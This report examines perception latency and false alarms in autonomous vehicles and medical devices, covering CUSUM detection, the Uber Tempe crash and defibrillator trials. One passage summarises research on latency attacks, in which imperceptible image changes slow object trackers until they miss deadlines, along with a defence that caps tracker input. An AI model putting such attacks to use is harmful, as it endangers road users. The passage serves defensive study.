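A system can have enough computing power and still respond late if it does things in the wrong order. Suppose a network needs 40 milliseconds to examine each object and has just started on a lorry 80 metres away when a cyclist appears 10 metres ahead. Ordinary AI software finishes examining the lorry first. If the cyclist is at the end of a list of ten objects, the network spends 360 milliseconds on the other nine before it examines the cyclist. Engineers call it *priority inversion* when an urgent task has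 to wait for a less urgent one.

Liu and colleagues address this delay with the design mentioned in the first section, in which a laser scanner finds the objects and the system examines the nearest ones first. Sorting alone is not enough, because the network may already be working on a distant object when a more urgent one appears, so they also divided the network into stages of several layers each. After every stage, the system can put the current object aside and turn to a more urgent one. If the lorry's 40 milliseconds of processing are split into four equal stages, the cyclist waits at most 10 milliseconds.

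The network can also give a rough answer after an early stage and a more precise one later. When there isn't time to process everything fully, the system uses only the rough answer for distant objects or examines them less often. This saves time without affecting the objects that matter most.

Distance is an imperfect measure of urgency. The system would process a parked car 10 metres away before an oncoming car 40 metres away, even though only the oncoming car is about to hit something. Time to collision would be a better criterion, but the system needs reliable speeds to calculate it. The method also depends on the laser scanner, since an object that the scanner misses never enters the queue.

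Weng and Yun also trade precision for time, but by using the smaller images mentioned in the previous section. At three-quarters of the width and height, an image has 44% fewer pixels and needs correspondingly less computing.

### Scoring a prediction when it is ready

Computer-vision researchers long tested object detectors by comparing each prediction with the image that produced it, which treats a detector that takes half a second as if it had answered instantly. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that accounts for the delay. At every moment, the test compares the detector's most recent output with where the objects are at that moment, even if the detector is still processing a newer image.

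They applied the test to street scenes from two US cities, filmed at 30 images a second. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 for how many objects a detector finds and how well it locates them. The best score fell from 38.0 under the usual test to 6.2 under the new one. Tracking the objects, predicting their movement and choosing better which images to process raised it to 17.8.

In a simulation with an unlimited number of graphics processors, the score rose only to 20.3. Any number of images could be processed in parallel, but each image still took as long as before. A faster processor could therefore raise the score further, so Li and colleagues went a little too far in concluding that the problem is fundamental, whatever the hardware.

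They also found that waiting for the next image can make a detector's answer less out of date. Suppose a detector needs 40 milliseconds to process an image and becomes free 27 milliseconds after the last one arrived, with the next due in 6. If it starts at once on the old image, its answer will be 67 milliseconds out of date. If it waits for the new image, its answer will come 6 milliseconds later but be only 40 milliseconds out of date.

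A detector can also learn to predict where the objects will be when its answer is ready. Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, trained one by pairing current sensor data with the correct boxes from a thirtieth of a second later. It detects movement by comparing its current data with those from the previous step, which adds less than a millisecond. It regained 71% of the accuracy lost to the delay on driving recordings and 91% on recordings of fast drones. With birds and insects, it scored 21 out of 100, compared with about 2 for the best ordinary detector.

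The prediction is always for 33 milliseconds ahead. The measured latency of the detector it builds on averaged 30 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card and exceeded 37 in one run out of ten, so after a slow run even the prediction is out of date. Prediction also can't account for a child who was still hidden behind the parked cars when the sensor took its data.

### Fast sensors in slower systems

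Sen and colleagues worked with *event cameras*, which record each change in brightness at a pixel as it happens, with a time resolution of microseconds, instead of taking complete pictures at regular intervals. This avoids motion blur and the wait for the next frame. But the detectors in the study collected these changes for 33 or 50 milliseconds before processing them, which took about another 30 milliseconds. The total delay from the first change in brightness to the finished detection can therefore be as long as with an ordinary camera.

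A motion sensor modelled on the human visual system drew a lot of attention in February 2026 for similar reasons. Nature Asia's press release *Robotics* (2026) describes a vision system that detects movement faster than humans and up to four times faster than existing methods. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, the sensor's transistors respond in about 100 microseconds. However, *Neuromorphic Hardware Enables Ultrafast Visual Perception Surpassing Human Capabilities* (2026), a statement from City University of Hong Kong, one of the institutions involved, gives a complete processing time of about 150 milliseconds, 1,500 times as long.

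The sensor saves time by marking the regions where something is moving, so that conventional software doesn't have to search the whole image. When the vehicle itself is moving, as it normally is when it has to brake for a pedestrian, much of the image changes at once, and Chip.pl reports that the advantage shrinks considerably.

### When the scene determines the workload

A detector's network may take the same time for every image, but the steps after it often do not. Many detectors first produce several overlapping candidate boxes for each object, then remove the duplicates. The common method compares candidates in pairs, so 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make almost 500,000. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as growing roughly with the square of the number of candidates, although the actual time also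 depends on how many weak candidates the software discards beforehand.

Newer detectors avoid this step, but tracking has a similar problem. The tracker compares each new detection with each object it is already tracking, so doubling both quadruples the number of comparisons. A busy market street can slow it down without anyone intending it.

Someone can also craft inputs that make a system do as much of this work as possible. The system may still recognise everything correctly, so an accuracy check would not reveal the delay. Research on older detectors reported that such inputs made inference take up to ten times as long.

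The tests in *TrackFlood* suggest a smaller effect on a complete modern system. The researchers changed the camera images by amounts too small for people to see. With a simple tracker, detection and tracking together took between 1.09 and 1.47 times as long as normal, and the system never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. In a separate stress test with changes four times as large, the same tracker took up to 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. Two more elaborate trackers took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline.

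Even the modest result assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely and can alter the digital image inside the system. Another tracker missed deadlines even with the smallest changes, mainly because it has a slow step whose duration does not depend on the number of detections, so its ordinary design was a bigger problem than the manipulation.

Whether a slower program causes a failure depends on the rest of the system, as Gu and colleagues explain in their survey. If a step normally takes 5% of the total time, making it ten times slower lengthens the total by 45%, which may still fit within the time limit. The same delay is more serious if unfinished frames pile up in a queue or the slow step holds up other programs on the same processor.

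The usual protection is to cap the number of items that enter a slow step. Capping its output does not help, because the work has already been done. *TrackFlood* reports that capping the tracker's input brought latency almost back to normal but also removed a considerable number of real detections, which in a crowd could include the person in front of the car.

### Slow models that advise and fast controllers that act

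Large language models and related models that process images are the slowest form of perception in use, but they can recognise risks for which nobody has written a rule. *Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for people at the roadside who might step into the road. It describes the scene in words, asks a language model who poses a risk, and outlines these people on a display in the driver's field of view, which counts as a hint in this report's terms.

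The original version took 16.76 seconds to process a two-second video clip. Newer components would cut this to an estimated 2.29 seconds, although the individual times reported add up to only 1.99. Most of the gain comes from measuring distances with a laser scanner or radar, which would take 0.2 seconds, instead of estimating them from the images, which took almost 15. The language model's time would fall only from 1.76 to 1.4 seconds, making it the source of most of the remaining delay.

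Xiang and colleagues argue that this is fast enough, because collision warnings usually come 1.5 to 4 seconds before impact and drivers would still have more than 1.5 seconds to react. Drivers would have that much time only when the warning comes near the upper end of that range. The system also has to record the clip before processing it, so the start of the clip is more than four seconds old when the hint appears. In a laboratory test with recorded videos, drivers identified pedestrian risks more accurately with the display than with a basic one (67% versus 55%), but the system has not been tested on a road.

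According to *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026), general-purpose video models take in a batch of images and give one answer, and running them again for every new image takes too much computation to be practical. They also haven't learned when not to respond, which matters for a system that should raise an alarm only when there is danger. The study tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which now have successors, but faster versions of the same design would still answer one batch at a time.

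The delay also varies with the length of the answer, because a language model produces its output one word or part of a word at a time. Limiting the length limits the delay, but it may cut the answer off before the model reaches its conclusion.

Many robot designs therefore combine a slow model with a fast controller. The slow model interprets the scene and decides what to do next, and the fast controller carries this out using fresh sensor data. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a large model plans 16 actions at a time. The robot performs ten actions a second, so the model delivers a new plan every 1.6 seconds. A small network corrects each action using the latest camera image. Its full loop takes 71 milliseconds, which is less than the 100 milliseconds between actions.

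The fast part can adjust a movement but not change the plan. By the time the robot performs the last of the 16 actions, the image the plan is based on is at least 1.5 seconds old. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time and may now be standing where the plan sends the robot. In Weng and Yun's simulations, delaying the commands by 200 milliseconds was enough to make cars crash.

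Old advice is less dangerous if it concerns things that change slowly. "There is a school on the right" remains useful for several seconds, while "the lane on the left is free" may be wrong after one second. Giving each piece of advice an expiry time would prevent the controller from following it too long, but the controller would then need a safe fallback for when no new advice arrives. It must also be able to brake for an obstacle without waiting for the slow model, since otherwise the whole system could react only as fast as that model.

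## How does a system decide when it has almost no time to gather evidence?

Even with an infinitely fast computer, a system would need time to decide, because one camera image is weak evidence. Ten images may be enough to tell whether a dark patch is a child or a shadow, but at 30 images a second they take a third of a second to arrive. After each reading, the system must either raise the alarm or wait for the next one. Statisticians call this problem *sequential detection* or *quickest change detection*. The theory describes fixed decision rules, but the readings those rules use can be a neural network's scores.

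### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a detector scores each image by how strongly it suggests that someone is in the way. On an empty road, the scores vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When a person steps out, the average rises to 1. The two ranges overlap so much that a single image is weak evidence either way. At 30 images a second, the detector gives an empty road a score above 1.5 about twice a second.

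The evidence in a score is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that score is with a person in the way, divided by how probable it is without one. Taking the logarithm allows the system to add up the evidence from successive images. In this example, a score of x contributes x − 0.5. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total W and never lets it fall below zero:

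new W = max(0, old W + x − 0.5)

The system keeps a running total, W, of the evidence that a pedestrian is in the way. It scores each image, adds the score to W, subtracts 0.5, and sets W to zero if the result is negative. Starting from zero, scores of −0.3, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9 give totals of 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 2.0. The system raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. On an empty road, each image lowers W by 0.5 on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. Once someone is in the way, W rises by an average of 0.5 per image. Because W never drops below zero, an hour of empty road doesn't delay the alarm when a pedestrian appears.

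In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the readings shift by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker but would have caused a false alarm at reading 112. An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each reading separately. It has the best chance of catching a change at the first reading, but it does badly with weak signals because it doesn't use earlier evidence.

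### What fewer false alarms cost

On an empty road, chance alone takes the total up to a threshold b at most about once in e^b images. To get one false alarm in γ images, a designer can therefore set the threshold at ln γ. After a real change, the total climbs by an average amount D per image, so the delay in images is roughly

ln γ / D

D is the information per sample, measured in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms. For a shift of d standard deviations, D = d²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats and a shift of two gives 2 nats.

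Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other rule can do substantially better than CUSUM when false alarms are rare. He measured the worst-case delay, when the danger begins at the least favourable moment after the least favourable readings. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this was the first optimality result of its kind. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that George Moustakides later showed CUSUM to be exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are not very rare. Xie and colleagues give the same formula for a less pessimistic measure of delay, so the limit on detection speed does not depend on Lorden's worst-case measure.

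The table applies the formula to a camera that takes 30 images a second.

| One false alarm per | Delay, shift of one standard deviation | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Delay, shift of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0.50 s | 7 m | 0.12 s |
| Hour | 0.77 s | 11 m | 0.19 s |
| Thousand hours | 1.23 s | 17 m | 0.31 s |
| Million hours | 1.69 s | 24 m | 0.42 s |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same amount of decision time, about 0.15 seconds for the weaker signal. That delay is small compared with the benefit, but there may not be enough time even for the first row. With the weaker signal and one false alarm an hour, deciding would take almost all of the 0.8 seconds available in the case of the hidden child.

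Strengthening the signal shortens the delay much more than accepting more false alarms does. At one false alarm per thousand hours, doubling the shift in the signal cuts the delay from 1.23 to 0.31 seconds. Accepting a thousand times as many false alarms, without changing the shift, cuts it only from 1.23 to 0.77 seconds.

### Why video frames break the formula

The calculation assumes that the readings vary independently, that the designer knows how they behave with and without danger, and that the change is sudden and lasting. It is also approximate and can be off by several images at settings like these.

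Video violates the assumption of independence more badly than the others, because a plastic bag that looks like a child in one image still looks like one a thirtieth of a second later. If each chance error lasts for five images, the camera provides only six independent images a second, and the delay for one false alarm an hour rises from 0.8 to about 3.3 seconds. If the designer overlooks this and keeps the old threshold, the system counts every error five times and would give a false alarm roughly every ten seconds.

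For the same reason, a faster camera helps less than the formula predicts. Raising the rate to 60 images a second nearly halves the calculated delay, but the extra images mostly repeat information already in the others.

The theory still applies when readings depend on each other, provided someone can describe the dependence. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the work of the statistician T. L. Lai, explains that in 1998 he extended the result to readings that depend on earlier ones. The rule then uses the probability of each reading given all the earlier ones, so an image that merely repeats the last one adds almost no evidence. For street scenes, however, nobody can specify these probabilities with much confidence, and a neural network's score is not a reliable measure of evidence unless somebody has checked it against real frequencies. Designers therefore have to measure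 the false alarm rate by driving, and the formula is mainly useful for predicting how the delay will grow if they reduce that rate.

The other assumptions are also wrong, but in ways that are more helpful to the system. A person who steps out in front of a car fills more of the image as the car approaches, so each new image usually provides more evidence than the last.

### How costs set the threshold

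The formula gives the delay for a chosen rate of false alarms, but it does not say which rate to choose. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a system had to decide at once, it should act when

p × harm of a miss > (1 − p) × harm of a false activation

where p is the probability that the danger is real. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false activation, the system should act as soon as p exceeds about 0.1%. In borderline cases it would then act 999 times for nothing for every time it was right. Since danger is rare, p starts out far below even that level, and the evidence has to raise it.

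A system that can wait has to weigh the benefit of another image against the harm from the delay. Lorden's theory treats every sample of delay as equally bad, which doesn't fit braking. While the car can still stop in time, waiting for another image only makes the stop harder. Past the last moment for a safe stop, waiting for one more image at 50 km/h means hitting the child at about 10 km/h instead of stopping just short, by the formula for late braking given earlier. The system should therefore require less evidence as the deadline approaches.

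Designers often use a simpler rule called a *confirmation delay*. The system acts only after detecting the danger several times in a row or continuously for a fixed time. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a person in 1% of images, independently each time. At 30 images a second, acting on single images would cause a false activation about every three seconds. Requiring three detections in a row would cause one about every nine hours, and would delay the response to a real person by only 67 milliseconds if the detector recognises the person in every image.

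Waiting for three detections in a row takes much longer when the detector often misses. If it recognises a distant or partly hidden person in half of the images, three in a row take 14 images on average, or almost half a second. A single miss resets the count to zero and discards the earlier detections, whereas CUSUM would only lower its total.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo, with one employee behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

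| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
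| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Those positions showed that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, which mattered far more than whether she was a bicycle or a vehicle. The software also wasn't designed to treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement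 of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

When the system finally recognised the emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It did not brake for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, looked for another path or left time for the operator to take over. According to the NTSB, Uber added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a *jerk* (the rate at which the braking builds up) above 5 m/s³.

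The pause took up 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The system did not sound an alert to the operator when the pause began. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone was streaming a television programme. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 63 km/h.

Even after the pause, the system braked as hard as it could only if this could still prevent the collision. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking harder to make the impact less severe.

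The effect of the pause depends on the other limits, and removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 50 and 55 km/h, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 40 km/h.

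Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two companies expected their radars to interfere with each other and the car's brake unit could not prioritise competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before the actual moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB also cites an independent track test in which the same car model avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

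The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It accepted that a short pause could be reasonable in an experimental system that makes many errors. But it objected that Uber had combined the pause with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, and had also removed other protections, including a second employee in the car.

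After the crash, Uber stopped suppressing braking, allowed the system to brake even if it could only soften an impact, and had it keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at up to 40 km/h instead of 72, so this does not show that suppressing braking was unnecessary at the old speed.

### Implanted defibrillators that waited longer

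An implanted defibrillator also has to decide whether a danger is real, and until about 2012 doctors usually programmed it to decide quickly. The device uses fixed rules and measures the intervals between heartbeats. If the heart rate stays above a set limit for a set time, it can send a short burst of rapid pacing to interrupt the abnormal rhythm or deliver a shock. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors accepted more false activations because they believed only rapid treatment could prevent deterioration and sudden death.

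Cardiologists call such a false activation *inappropriate therapy*. The usual cause is a fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers of the heart and is rarely an immediate threat to life. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial in which such rhythms accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks. Patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of dying. This does not prove that the shocks caused the deaths, because a failing heart raises both the risk of death and the chance of developing the rhythms that trigger these shocks.

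MADIT-RIT, a trial that the cardiologist Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device. The table shows how long the device waited under each program before treating a fast rhythm.

| Arm | 170 to 199 beats a minute | 200 to 249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
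| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s |

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that, at any given time, patients in the high-rate arm were 79% less likely than those with conventional programming to have a first inappropriate therapy (hazard ratio 0.21) and 55% less likely to die from any cause (hazard ratio 0.45). Inappropriate therapy fell by a similar amount in the arm whose devices waited longer. For deaths in that arm, BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) gives a hazard ratio of 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.02, which just includes no effect. Patients in the three arms fainted equally often, so there was no sign that either alternative to conventional programming left them in danger.

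The reason for the lower mortality is less certain than the reduction in false activations. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a report from the conference where Moss presented the trial, reports that the researchers suspected inappropriate shocks had done less damage to the heart muscle. They also noted that few patients had died and asked for more research. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating and suggests that the pacing bursts may do harm as well as the shocks.

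The American College of Cardiology also notes a drop in *appropriate* therapy. Devices that waited longer apparently gave many of the slower dangerous rhythms time to stop by themselves. The conventional devices had identified such rhythms correctly but treated them unnecessarily, an error that is neither a miss nor a false activation.

Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, changed only how much evidence the device needed. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be short, and the longer one required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer setting means waiting at least 9 seconds instead of 5.4. In both settings, a few slower beats do not restart the count. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer setting reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

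A less cautious approach also had encouraging results. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, and the doctors attributed no deaths to the programming. But the registry had no comparison group, and 1.9% of patients had symptoms from rhythms between 170 and 220 that their devices left untreated.

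Doctors changed their recommendations after MADIT-RIT. According to a Japanese registry study, *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, the zone for immediate treatment should now start at 200 to 250 beats a minute, instead of 185 to 200. Below that, from 170 beats a minute, the device should wait 60 seconds or only record the rhythm. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that 7% of patients with modern programming receive inappropriate shocks over four years. It also warns that some patients need early treatment, because they may lose consciousness and injure themselves during a long wait.

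New recommendations do not reach every device. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that far more people live with a defibrillator programmed under the old rules than receive a new one each year. Somebody has to reprogram each of those older devices individually.

### When waiting helps and when it kills

Waiting helped the heart patients because many of the dangerous rhythms stopped during the wait and most of the others could still be treated afterwards. At 180 beats a minute, the heart usually still pumps enough blood to keep the patient conscious, and a shock a few seconds later can still work. In Tempe, the danger was very unlikely to pass by itself in the last 1.2 seconds, and each metre the car travelled without braking left it less distance in which to slow down.

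The harm from acting unnecessarily also differed. A shock is painful and may injure the heart, so an unnecessary one does harm every time. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous mainly if another car is following closely, and the system can release the brakes as soon as the hazard turns out to be a shadow.

The two designs also set their waiting times in opposite ways. In MADIT-RIT's delayed arm, the wait fell from 60 seconds to 2.5 seconds as the heart rhythm became more dangerous. Uber's system responded to mild conflicts without a pause and waited one second only when it needed to brake hard, which was when it had the least time left. A pause limited to a tenth of the time to collision would have lasted 0.12 seconds in the Tempe crash.

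A system can also take a mild action while it gathers more evidence. Defibrillators often try a burst of pacing before a shock, although MADIT-RIT raised doubts that pacing is harmless. A car can brake lightly during the pause, then release the brakes or brake harder when the next images arrive. Uber's system did not brake during its second of suppression, so the delay meant to avoid a false activation did nothing to protect the woman in front of the car.

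## Why are most alarms false when danger is rare, and how do people respond?

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms, because safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones. This is true of both fixed rules and neural networks.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose a collision detector checks the road once a second, and there is danger in one second out of 100,000, or about once in 28 hours of driving. The detector catches 99.9% of dangers and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of safe seconds. Over ten million seconds, it catches nearly all of the 100 dangers but also gives about 10,000 false alarms, because almost all of those seconds are safe. Only about 1% of its alarms are true, and the driver hears a false one every 17 minutes on average.

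Bayes' rule gives the share of true alarms for any detector:

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of intervals with danger (the *base rate*), h is the share of dangers the detector catches, and f is the share of safe intervals in which it gives an alarm. The table uses an h of 99.9%.

| Alarms in safe intervals (f) | True alarms if danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 intervals | True alarms if danger occurs in 1 of 100,000 intervals |
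|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 50% |

Catching the last 0.1% of dangers would barely change these figures. For most alarms to be true, f must be smaller than p, so the rarer the danger, the fewer false alarms the detector can raise.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had already built sensitive detectors with low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would be true. Experience with other technologies suggested that drivers would dislike the false ones.

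Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a system makes many decisions. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) presents a learned detector for wearable heart monitors with a false positive rate of 4.7%. Since a heart beats about 100,000 times a day, the paper estimates that the detector would raise about 4,700 false alarms daily. It estimates that requiring five suspicious beats in a row would cut that to fewer than 500 but add a delay of a few seconds.

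### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means turning to other things while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a danger, its user can still safely turn to other things while it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its permitted range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but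 missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Students whose alarm often missed problems still complied quickly when it did sound, responding in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.91 seconds for the group with no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first. They took 1.3 seconds longer than the group whose alarm often missed problems, and a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres in that time.

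Both kinds of error harmed reliance. The researchers measured how well students controlled the target before anything had happened in a trial. The error score averaged 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups could be due to chance. Students whose alarm often missed had good reason to keep checking the gauge, but those with false alarms apparently checked it too, without good reason. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to distrust the whole system.

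Each group had about eight students, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also made danger far more common than it usually is. In the group with false alarms, 56% of the alarms were true, and responses still slowed. The experiment doesn't show how people respond when only 1% of alarms are true.

### A month of hospital alarms

Intensive care units have much more experience of this problem than carmakers do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors, which used fixed rules, produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, which are closer to hints in this report's terms, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

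Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for a type of slow heartbeat.

Many of the true alarms did not require action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 true alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. However, all 12 were life-threatening, so Drew and colleagues reject waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm. A ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the 168 alarms.

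Besides the rarity of danger, weak signals and the monitor's poor use of its channels also caused false alarms. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeat produced weak signals in six of the seven available channels, and the monitor did not properly use the seventh, where the signal was strong enough. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the beats were visible in at least one channel.

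Unsuitable settings were another cause, and they trigger repeated alarms at the same bed for as long as they remain in place. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's standard limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the irregular rhythm, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

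People who hear too many alarms become less responsive to them, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a US hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Their own study, in San Francisco, counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* finds that excessive alarms increase nurses' stress and reduce their trust in the equipment. It also describes a program that notifies nurses when they have repeatedly silenced the same alarm, so that they can adjust the limit for that patient.

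### Learned filters

A learned filter uses the signals behind an alarm to let it through or suppress it. Several recent filters use VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia from three US hospitals. Experts judged 71% of the alarms false.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, trained a neural network that can keep an alarm, suppress it or leave it for a person to review. On 482 test alarms, the best version suppressed 74.8% of the false ones and 1.5% of the genuine ones. Genuine alarms would then rise from 28% of all alarms to about 60% of those remaining.

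The network in Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues' *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) dismissed even more false alarms, 459 out of 536, but it also dismissed 51 of 227 genuine ones. That trade is worthwhile only if losing a genuine alarm does less than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The corresponding figure for Syed and Yasaei's filter is about 125, although it is based on only about two lost alarms. Neither figure accounts for the many genuine alarms that need no treatment, or for the possibility that nurses may respond faster when fewer alarms are false.

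A common score for these filters treats suppressing a genuine alarm as five times as bad as letting a false one through. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a score of 85.1 out of 100 for a network that also learns to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure curve. Syed and Yasaei's network scored 83.3. Five is a low weight for an error that could kill a patient, so a high score alone does not make a filter safe.

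Syed and Yasaei also tried to guarantee that genuine alarms would make up no more than a chosen share of the suppressed ones. Such a limit can make a filter look safer than it is, because most alarms are false to begin with. A larger test scored each of the 1,441 genuine alarms three times, for a total of 4,323. With a 10% limit, the filter silenced 690 of these, or 16%, though they made up only 7% of everything it suppressed. With a 5% limit, which Syed and Yasaei base their claims on, it silenced 105, or 2.4%.

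The guarantee requires a lot of labelled data. In the larger test, the method could certify the 5% limit in 11 of 15 runs, but in only one when the researchers chose the settings on one set of alarms and checked them on another. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but VTaC averages more than two alarms per recording.

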